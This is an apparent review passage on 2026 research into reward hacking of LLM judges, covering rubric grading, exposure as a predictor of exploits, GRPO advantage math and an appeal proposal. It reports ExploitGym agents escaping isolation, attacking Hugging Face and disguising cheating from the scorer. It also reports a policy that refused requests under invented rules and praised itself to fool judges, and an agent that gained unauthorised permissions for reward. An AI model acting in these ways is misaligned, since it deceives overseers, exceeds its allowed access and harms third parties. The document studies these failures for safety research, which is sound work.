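Neither argument settles how a real policy will respond to a better judge. Three studies from 2026 tested this by training policies against judges of different quality and checking the results with a measure that wasn't used in the reward. Better judges generally reduced or delayed exploits, but didn't always improve the policies' work.

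### Medical and science rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The four main runs differed only in the subject and in which judge graded the answers against the rubrics. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, and the strong judge was gpt-oss-120b. Before training, the researchers compared both judges with the majority verdict of three reference judges. On medical answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of criteria and the strong judge 4.8%. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%.

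Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three reference judges rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

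These shares are much higher than the judges' ordinary error rates because they cover only new credits. They can also rise without any increase in the number of undeserved credits. For example, if a policy gains 60 deserved and 40 undeserved credits early in training, then 20 deserved and 40 undeserved credits later, the undeserved share rises from 40% to 67% only because real progress has slowed.

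Progress under the weak judge slowed and then partly reversed. On medical questions, the policy's score from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while its score from the weak judge kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with learned reward models. But the policy still ended well above its starting score, so training against even the weak judge improved it.

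HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, gave a similar result. The policy scored 0.214 before training. Under the weak judge it peaked at 0.293 and ended at 0.277, while under the strong judge it peaked at 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The final improvement under the weak judge was therefore roughly three-fifths of that under the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the scores they list imply about 19%.

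Making the policy larger didn't solve the problem. Policies with 14 or 32 billion parameters that were trained on medical questions under the weak judge earned higher scores from the reference judges. But the share of their new credits that was undeserved still started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The judges' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. Sometimes a judge credited an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one that listed two symptoms when the criterion required three. Sometimes it credited a statement that the answer implied but never made. And sometimes it accepted an answer that was on the right topic but lacked the specific claim the criterion required. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made all three kinds in nearly the same proportions.

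Developers could limit the damage by stopping training in time, but the training score from the weak judge didn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a useful signal in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers without the rubric. As training teaches the policy what the rubric rewards, the probabilities with and without the rubric move closer together. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the reference judges' score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. It requires no outside judge, but it shows only how closely the policy's answers resemble answers written to satisfy the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric.

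### When the rubric leaves something out

The measurements so far concern judge error, because the training judge and the reference judges marked the same criteria. To look for criteria missing from the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference models to compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it.

For the medical policy trained with the strong judge, the models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the original policy's answer on 78.4% without it. The table gives the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

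| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, and less than 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. During training, the share of content criteria the policy met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of criteria about avoiding faults it met fell from 52% to 50%. Its answers became almost three times as long.

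*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from the same collection of rubrics, a question about the age at which children usually get a common elbow injury. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires each of two names for the injury to appear at least twice. A judge that applied these criteria perfectly would still reward a longer and more repetitive answer than a parent would want.

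This is a failure of coverage, which a judge can't fix by marking the same criteria more accurately. More accurate marking did reduce the harm, though. In ratings by one of the reference models, overall quality in medicine fell by 0.95 points under the strong judge and 2.26 under the weak one. In science, it fell by 0.31 and 1.65 points, respectively.

The models that rated answers without a rubric were told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. The scale for factual correctness also depends on the number of errors, so an answer three times as long can score lower even if each claim is as reliable as before. That may have happened here, because answers that met more of the "include this" criteria contained more false claims, but not a higher share of them. A patient who reads the longer answer still sees more false claims, but the policy's individual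 claims haven't necessarily become less reliable.

The preference for the original policy was also much weaker on HealthBench's questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench's own score rose over the same training, but 76% of the weight in its rubrics is for things to include, so the score has some of the same blind spot and is only a partly independent check.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once and had no doctors compare the answers from before and after training. They also didn't rebalance the rubrics to see whether quality would recover, so the link between the missing criteria and the decline is plausible but unproven.

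### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang and colleagues, also mostly at Scale AI, tried to make an existing rubric harder to exploit without rewriting it. At each training step, they left out a random 30% or 50% of a question's criteria and scored all 16 of the policy's answers on the rest. A policy that opens every answer with a summary to satisfy one criterion is then rewarded for it only some of the time. An answer that is better in many ways still earns more, whichever criteria remain.

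Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, which weaken this protection. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping criteria with similar wording and leaving out whole groups, which raises the chance of leaving out all three to 50%.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then tested them on questions from other sources with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. The reference judge costs 20 times as much per word, so developers seldom use such a model to score every training answer. The table shows the reference judge's scores for the largest policy, which has 8 billion parameters.

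| Criteria left out | Medical: best score | Medical: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Leaving out some of the criteria during training slows the decline after the peak but doesn't prevent it. In science, the policy trained on half the criteria still fell about 16 points from its best score, compared with 22 points for the policy trained on all of them. The training judge still credited about 30% of the criteria that the reference judge rejected, down from 37%. Leaving out 60% of the criteria, which the researchers tried only in medicine, led to a slightly lower score late in training than leaving out none.

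Stopping early might work better. The ordinary science run scored 67.5 at its best, ten points above the late average of the run with half the criteria removed. The best of many noisy measurements overstates performance somewhat, but probably not by ten points. A developer would need a way to recognise the peak, such as occasional checks by an expensive judge or the signal Mahmoud and colleagues found.

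The medical evidence is weak. The largest medical gain, 3 points, came from a 4-billion-parameter policy that averaged 26.2 with half the criteria removed and 23.2 with all of them kept. When Yang and colleagues repeated the run with half the criteria removed, the policy averaged 23.1, which is no improvement. Nearly every other setting had only one run. The science results are more convincing because scores improved at all three model sizes and both dropout rates.

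Randomly omitting criteria also can't add one that nobody wrote. The reference judge in this study graded with rubrics too, so it remains unclear whether someone judging without a rubric would find the answers better.

### School mathematics with an answer key

In mathematics, an answer key can replace the reference judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) used word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, the two policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems. Eight judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, each supervised one or both policies, for a total of 12 pairings and 42 training runs.

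The judge received the problem and the policy's solution but not the correct answer. It answered whether the solution was right without writing out any reasoning, and the policy's reward was the judge's confidence in "yes". Wang measured each judge's initial quality by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct solution higher than a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For each judge, he also fixed a threshold that 80% of correct solutions initially passed, and tracked how many wrong solutions passed it during training.

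The table shows the results for the smaller policy, which started at 33%.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted in steps 101–150 | Test problems solved at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.885 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.844 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.842 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.829 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
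| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.762 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.759 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.740 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

Policies fooled the better judges less often, but by the end of training even the best judge accepted nearly half of the wrong solutions. Within each model family, the policy fooled the larger judge less often. Size was a poor predictor across families, since three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters finished with very different error rates.

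The exploits were mostly ordinary-looking wrong solutions, with no strange phrases or tampering. In one example, the larger policy correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. The best judge accepted the solution with a confidence of 0.82. This supports the idea that exploits can look almost identical to competent work, and that a judge has to do the arithmetic itself to tell them apart.

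Training against better judges preserved the policies' ability to solve problems but hardly improved it. Under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, both policies solved problems as well at the end of training as at the start, while under most of the weaker judges they got worse. Average accuracy on the test problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points at any check in any of the 12 pairings.

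To find out whether the judges were responsible for the lack of progress, Wang trained the same policies with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller policy's rose by 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it may not have improved at all. The smaller policy's lack of progress can't be attributed to the judges, because a nearly perfect reward didn't produce clear progress either.

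The judges probably limited how well the larger policy learned, but the evidence that the best judge did so is weak. At step 150, the larger policy solved about 65% of the 200 test problems when trained on the answer key and 61% when trained with the best judge. A four-point difference is close to the sampling error for a test of that size.

These accuracy figures come from greedy decoding, in which the policy always picks its most likely next word. Accuracy improved much more when the policy picked its words partly at random, as it does in training. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy had risen by 23 points on random samples but by only 3.5 points with greedy decoding, and the 3.5-point gain could be chance. Training had mainly made the policy's random samples more like the answers it already gave with greedy decoding. The same thing happened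 when the reward came from the answer key. A user who draws random samples would see a real improvement, but the policy had learned to solve hardly any new problems.

### What twelve pairings can't settle

A judge might resist exploits because it is good in itself, or because it is much better than the policy. The difference matters for the counterclaim, which predicts trouble when a policy outgrows its judge. If resistance depends on the judge's lead over the policy, the judge has to improve as the policy does; otherwise, a good judge could stay reliable without improving.

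Wang defined the gap as

logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy),

where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) stretches out differences near 0 and 1. Before running the main comparison, he chose two pairs of runs in which the two explanations made different predictions. In one pair, the smaller policy with a 3-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 2.40, and the larger policy with a 7-billion-parameter judge had a gap of 1.49. If a wide gap protects the judge, the first judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, the policy got halfway to fooling it completely after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the second judge. The other pair pointed the same way.

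These comparisons are evidence against the gap as the whole explanation, but the full set of 12 pairings can't separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's AUC. The final extent of the hacking had a correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with the gap, and the 95% interval for the difference between those correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. Each policy's starting accuracy is a constant, so among runs with the same policy, the gap and the AUC rank the judges in the same order. Only comparisons between policies can separate the two explanations, and the study has just two policies, both weak.

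It also has no clear case of a policy that is stronger than its judge. A judge with 0.6 billion parameters supervised a policy with 1.5 billion, but the judge solved 58.5% of the test problems itself, almost as many as the policy's 61%. The policy fooled both this judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter comparison judge almost completely, so the comparison could not show whether the smaller judge was easier to fool.

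The study covers one kind of problem and has two to four runs per pairing. Wang discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction, and he says he checked the results. The clearest finding is that better judges in the same family resisted better. The finding about the gap needs a test with more policies, including some much stronger than their judges.

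### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu and colleagues, at Meta and Yale, studied general requests, such as those for essays and advice, which have no answer key. Their reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each answer from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used them as judges for three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the reference judge's.

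The policies hacked the judges that scored without reasoning, at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the hacking took longer to appear and the reference score peaked higher. A penalty for moving far from the original policy didn't prevent the hacking, and neither did giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric that the reference judge had written for each request.

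Reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from the reference judge kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply.

A static test of the judges would not have predicted which one trained the higher-scoring policies. On a scale of agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 85.9. But the policies trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge received much higher scores from the reference judge.

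The policy based on Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, justify the refusal with an invented rule, and add a favourable assessment of its own response. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers read. The reference judge gave such answers high scores even though its instructions already warned against attempts to manipulate it, and several rounds of stricter instructions didn't help.

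The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on this part, just above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder general questions. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, learned a related form of deception and scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions.

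The other two policies, based on Qwen models, scored much lower on the benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model made the difference. The result shows that a small policy can find a trick that fools much larger judges, but not that every policy will.

Reasoning helped only under certain conditions. When the researchers trained reasoning judges to match the reference judge's scores without showing them its reasoning, the policies hacked them much as they had hacked the judges that didn't reason. Judges that learned to reason only briefly, in about 43 tokens per verdict, were also easier to exploit than those that used nearly 1,000.

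Imitating the reference judge's reasoning may also have passed on some of its mistakes. A policy that exploits an ordinary small judge finds errors specific to that judge, so the reference score falls, but one that exploits a close imitation is more likely to find errors that both judges make, so the reference score rises. The experiments fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

### Why agreement between judges isn't proof of quality

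Two judges can agree on nearly everything and still share a serious mistake. Suppose they agree on 950 of 1,000 ordinary answers, and one of those 950 is a worthless answer that both accept. That mistake has almost no effect on their measured agreement. If training then makes the policy write only answers of that kind, the judges will agree on every answer even though all of them are worthless.

Training selects for outputs that fool the training judge, so a second judge is a useful check only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Wong and colleagues tried three judges that had not been used in training, and they missed many of the same exploits.

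A better training judge could make checking solutions with a different judge less useful. Wang took wrong solutions that had fooled the Qwen judges and showed them to a Llama model that hadn't been used in those runs. Solutions that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge rarely fooled the Llama model. Those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges fooled it somewhat more often, although in some cases the scoring program had misread a correct answer. If a good judge rejects the crude exploits, other judges may also miss the ones that remain.

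In the study by Liu and colleagues, reading the outputs exposed the deception because a person can easily recognise a refusal to write an essay. Reading would help less with a subtly wrong medical answer, where the reader might need as much expertise as the judge.

### Why the studies reached different results

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Wang | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Medical and science questions | School mathematics | General requests |
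| What the judge gave | A verdict on each criterion | Confidence that the answer was right | An overall score |
| Length of training | About 475 steps | 150 to 250 steps | Up to 1,200 steps |
| Main yardstick | Three larger models, with and without the rubric | Answer key | One larger model, then a benchmark |

The tasks required different kinds of improvement. In the rubric study, the policy could already do most of what the rubrics rewarded. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in its prompt, it scored 0.75 on the medical questions before any training, about twice the best score it reached when trained with the weak judge and not shown the criteria. Training mainly had to teach it what to include, so even a weak judge could raise its score quickly. In the mathematics study, the policy had to solve problems that it usually got wrong, and even 150 steps of training with the answer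 key improved it little.

Strength alone doesn't explain the difference between the judges, because gpt-oss-120b was both the strong training judge for Mahmoud and colleagues and the judge that the Llama policy fooled in the study by Liu and colleagues. The form of the judgment may explain part of the difference. A refusal to answer a medical question would fail nearly every rubric criterion that requires a particular fact, whereas a judge that gives one overall score can be persuaded that refusing was correct. But rubrics can't be the whole explanation, because the policies still hacked the 14-billion-parameter judge that used them.

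The length of training may matter as much. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reference scores began to rise sharply only after 700 steps, and all of the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues ended before that point. A stable rate of undeserved credits over 475 steps is good evidence about runs of that length, but a policy might discover a new exploit later. Wang's runs also involved much less training than their step counts suggest, because he used only 64 answers per step, far fewer than Liu and colleagues did.

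A different choice of measures could have reversed two of the conclusions. The strong-judge medical policy would have looked successful if judged only by the panel with the rubric, as would the policy that refused to write essays if judged only by the reference model and the benchmark. Persuasive writing can't raise a score based on the answer key, but the key applies only to tasks with a definite answer and doesn't measure the quality of the explanation. The most informative experiment would train a capable policy for a thousand steps or more against a strong reasoning judge, on hard problems with an answer key hidden from both. None of the three studies did this, so they leave open whether training against a strong judge would eventually lead such a policy to solve more problems or only to make mistakes that are harder to catch.

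## Which flaws a policy finds, and why hard tasks favour them

The third sense of "easiest" is what a policy finds first, which depends on the starting policy as well as the judge. Lyu and colleagues combined both factors in a single measure, exposure, and used it to predict before training which flaw a policy would exploit first.

### Exposure

An exploit's exposure is

p × FPR,

where p, its propensity, is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the exploit, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for answers of that kind. Lyu and colleagues sampled 256 answers at each training step, so 256 times the exposure is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in the first step.

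In one run, the policy exploited the more common of two tricks first, although the judge accepted the other more often. The more common trick appeared in 2.5% of the starting policy's answers and the judge accepted it 69% of the time, which gave about 4.3 rewarded exploits per step. The other appeared in only 0.7% of answers and the judge accepted it 86% of the time, which gave about 1.5 per step.

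The policy in these experiments was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, and the tasks were mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Each of the seven judges saw the correct answer beside the policy's answer and only had to decide whether they matched. On ordinary answers, the six judges that the researchers measured were 93% to 99% accurate, yet most of the seven also accepted some strings that contained no mathematics. Larger judges were not always harder to fool. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, almost never accepted such a string, while a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, run without reasoning, accepted one of them on 85% of problems.

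The untrained policy hardly ever used these tricks. Even if a judge had accepted every one, the exposure would have been about 70 times lower than that of any trick that policies exploited first. The researchers therefore planted all 14 with a short round of fine-tuning, in which each trick replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these doses across three starting policies, so that each trick appeared once at each dose.

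Four judges each supervised training on hard problems and on easy ones, from all three starting policies. Three more judges supervised training on hard problems only. Three control runs with no planted tricks brought the total to 36 runs of 300 steps each. The researchers counted a trick as having taken hold when the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge rose by at least 5 percentage points at two checks in a row.

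The table shows how often each measure picked out the trick that took hold first. The last two columns come from later runs, for which the researchers recorded their predictions before training.

| Measure | 12 main runs in which a trick took hold | 4 runs with one trick blocked | 6 runs with only two planted tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 0 | 2 |
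| Propensity alone | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers chose the later runs so that exposure would disagree with one of the other measures, which partly explains why those measures did badly there. In five of the 12 main runs, the winning trick had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

Exposure also predicted when a trick took hold. The step number was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, at about 140 for two rewarded exploits per step and 70 for four. In the main runs, no trick took hold with fewer than 1.9 rewarded exploits per step, or about 0.75% of answers.

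Blocking the trick the policy had exploited first gave little protection. In two of the later runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected it, and the policy exploited another trick instead, only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Two of the judges were the fine-tuned model from Huang and colleagues' study, described earlier, and its base model. The fine-tuned judge had higher static accuracy, 98% against 93%. But it accepted two of the planted tricks on more than 60% of problems, while the base model accepted one on 13% and the other on 37%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in only one.

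The false-positive rate was almost as good as exposure at separating the tricks that took hold from those that didn't (0.94 against 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but exposure was much better at predicting which trick would take hold first.

Because the researchers had to plant the tricks, these experiments show which flaw a policy exploits once it already has some tendency to use several, but not whether policies develop such tendencies by themselves. In the main runs, the planted tricks made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would include by accident. The runs with two planted tricks are more realistic because the tricks made up only 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment in which reward hacks in 1% of the fine-tuning data were enough to make the behaviour return during reinforcement learning. A larger policy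 may find exploits outside the 14 known kinds.

### When a second exploit takes over

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first trick has spread. In six runs a second trick took hold later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In three of the runs with two planted tricks, the second had replaced the first by step 300, although it had started with only 0.9 to 1.5 rewarded exploits per step.

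GRPO compares each output with the average for its group. Early in training on hard problems, the judges that policies exploited accepted around 21% of answers, so a trick with a 69% acceptance rate did far better than average. Once that trick makes up most of each group, the average is close to 69%. A trick with an 86% acceptance rate can still become more common, but honest attempts that succeed 17% of the time are now far below average, and training makes them rarer.

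The policy must still be using the better-accepted trick by then. In one run, that trick had disappeared from the policy's answers before it could benefit, and the first trick stayed. Exposure is therefore the best predictor of which flaw the policy will settle on in a short run, while in a long run it may settle on the one the judge accepts most readily.

### Flaws that policies find late or never

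Some flaws take much longer than 300 steps to find. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a testbed that adds a known flaw to a rubric judge. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores an answer against the rubric. Another checks whether the answer has an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it does. The added flaw doesn't affect the first score, so the researchers can see when the reward diverges from quality, at least as the model measures quality.

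They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on two kinds of task. The odds ratio in the table compares how common each feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value below 1 means the feature was less common in good answers.

| Feature that earns the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
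| Fixed format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| Phrases of blessing | Following instructions | – | Never |
| Self-praise | Health questions | 0.57 | 460 |
| Certain words | Health questions | 0.91 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Health questions | 1.02 | 68 |
| Fixed format | Health questions | – | Never |

Every feature earned the same bonus when the judge detected it, so the size of the reward can't explain these differences. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two unexploited features were too rare in answers to those tasks, which fits the idea of exposure.

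For the other six, the researchers suggest the odds ratio as the explanation. Training that rewards quality also makes a feature more common if it tends to appear in good answers, so the policy soon collects the bonus regularly. The same training works against features that tend to appear in poor answers. Within each task, hacking always started earlier for features with higher odds ratios. With only three features per task, that pattern would arise by chance about once in 36 tries, so the explanation is plausible but needs testing on more cases. The order also stayed the same when the researchers changed the size of the bonus, although a larger bonus made hacking start sooner.

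The effort an exploit required affected how quickly it spread after the policy found it. In most runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced correctly only 66% of the time even when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Its use took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus.

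The exploits that policies found last did the most damage. On a health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. With the bonus for self-praise, it ended at 36.1, lower than with either of the features that policies exploited earlier. A developer who stopped either self-praise run at step 400 would have seen no sign of the problem.

### Why hard problems favour exploits

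In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to use the tricks in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems with planted tricks and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Before training, the policy had solved each hard problem once or twice in eight attempts and each easy one five to seven times.

Part of the explanation is how GRPO scales rewards. Suppose that a share q of the eight outputs in a group earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is q, so each rewarded output is 1 − q above it. GRPO divides this by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, √(8q(1 − q)/7), which gives each rewarded output an advantage of

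√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the output.

| Rewarded outputs in a group of eight | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 |
| 2 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 |
| 7 | 0.35 |

An exploit on a hard problem is often the only output in its group that earns a reward, so it gets a large advantage. On an easy problem, several correct solutions earn the reward too, so the exploit's advantage is smaller. The judges that policies exploited accepted the exploits equally often on hard and easy problems. But early in training they accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so training reinforced an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as strongly on the hard problems.

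Dividing by the standard deviation is only part of the cause. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without this step, an accepted exploit would still gain about twice as much on a hard problem as on an easier one, because it would be further above its group's average.

Rejected exploits matter too, because they pull down the exploit's average reward. The average advantage of an exploit, counting both accepted and rejected attempts, is proportional to

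(FPR − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

An exploit therefore spreads only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the average output for the same problem. Suppose a judge accepts an exploit 60% of the time. The exploit does far better than average on hard problems, where the judge accepts 21% of all answers, but slightly worse on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64%, so training gradually removes it there. This explains how some exploits could earn as many as nine rewards per step on easy problems without spreading.

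The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so comparing them doesn't completely isolate the effect of difficulty. But the result agrees with Wong and colleagues' finding that training on easier problems reduced hacking in a coding task, where the policy discovered the exploit without any planting.

### Tasks with no honest route

As a task gets harder, exploits make up a larger share of the rewarded outputs. The trick in the first example earned a reward in about 1.7% of the starting policy's answers. If the policy solves 76% of the problems, about 2% of the rewarded answers use the trick. The share rises to about 9% if the policy solves 17%, and to about 63% if it solves 1%. If the task is impossible, every rewarded answer is an exploit or some other mistake by the judge.

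A missing file or a broken tool can make a task impossible by accident. OpenAI found such cases when it investigated an incident in July 2026. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives an agent a known software vulnerability and asks it to build a working attack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, and hundreds took part in breaking into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

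The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. Agents were also more likely to take part when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible by mistake. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* estimates that only 60% to 70% of the benchmark's tasks are possible, because the vulnerabilities come from real software and some don't allow the kind of attack the task requires. Models have solved 78% of the tasks, perhaps because they can sometimes produce the right answer without using the specified vulnerability.

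Accounts of what the agents were trying to do differ in emphasis. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's report also describes agents trying to find solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. An AI classifier reviewed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The categories overlap, and METR didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

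Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any of their tasks. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they put much of their effort into making the cheating look legitimate. Expecting a stricter judge might have made honest work more attractive on a solvable task, but these tasks often had no honest solution, so it only gave the agents a reason to disguise their cheating better.

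Commentators disagree about how much to blame the tasks. The newsletter EHO Musings emphasises that the agents had a clear definition of success but no acceptable way to fail. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* argues that it is hard to see the agents as following instructions, because the benchmark normally tells them to use the specified vulnerability. METR found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the report that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer.

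These readings are compatible, because an impossible task can create pressure to cheat without determining how a policy responds. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the message board out of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, so most agents with unsolved tasks probably didn't take part. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

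The incident happened during a test, so it doesn't directly show what training reinforces. OpenAI's review of earlier training runs is more relevant. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent gained extra permissions on its machine, used them to change the time and earned the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of unauthorised probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the research model. The advantage formula predicts this increase when the only rewarded outputs are unauthorised ones, although other features of the training could have contributed. METR's investigation didn't cover training, so this evidence comes from OpenAI alone.

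### Letting a policy appeal

One proposed remedy is to let the policy stop at any point and appeal on the grounds that the task is impossible. It would have to provide checkable evidence, such as proof that a necessary file is missing, and state the probability that the appeal will succeed. A separate judge would rule on the appeal and pass unclear cases to more expensive judges, with a person as the last resort. If the appeal succeeded, the attempt would not count as a failure.

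The obvious danger is that a policy might make false appeals, by mistaking a hard task for an impossible one or inventing a fault to escape a low reward. The proposal deals with exaggeration by using the Brier score to grade the policy's stated probability that its appeal will succeed. A policy that states a probability a loses (1 − a)² if the appeal succeeds and a² if it fails, so it does best on average by stating its honest estimate. For example, if an appeal has a 20% chance of success, a policy that states 95% loses 0.72 on average, while one that states 20% loses 0.16.

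But this scoring only teaches the policy to predict the appeal judge's decisions. A policy that has learned to fool that judge can correctly predict that a false appeal will succeed. Suppose a successful appeal earned as much as a solved task, and the judge upheld 10% of false appeals. Appealing would then earn more on average than attempting any problem the policy solves less than 10% of the time. The appeal would itself become an exploit, and its advantage would be largest on the hardest tasks. Giving no reward for a successful appeal reduces this incentive without removing it, because training makes failed attempts less likely but would not do the same to attempts cancelled by an appeal.

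Scoring appeals could also teach a policy never to appeal, since it can't lose points for an appeal it doesn't file. The proposal would therefore sometimes require the policy to state how likely an appeal would be to succeed, and would include some tasks that the developers know to be impossible. The policy might learn to recognise those tasks and appeal only on them, so the random checks would have to continue.

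Appeals should work best when the fault is easy to demonstrate. Anybody can confirm that a file is missing, but proving that a vulnerability can't lead to a working attack requires ruling out every possible attack. METR notes that ExploitGym's creators couldn't always tell whether a working attack was possible. An appeal process might have caught many of the broken tasks in OpenAI's training but fewer of those in ExploitGym.

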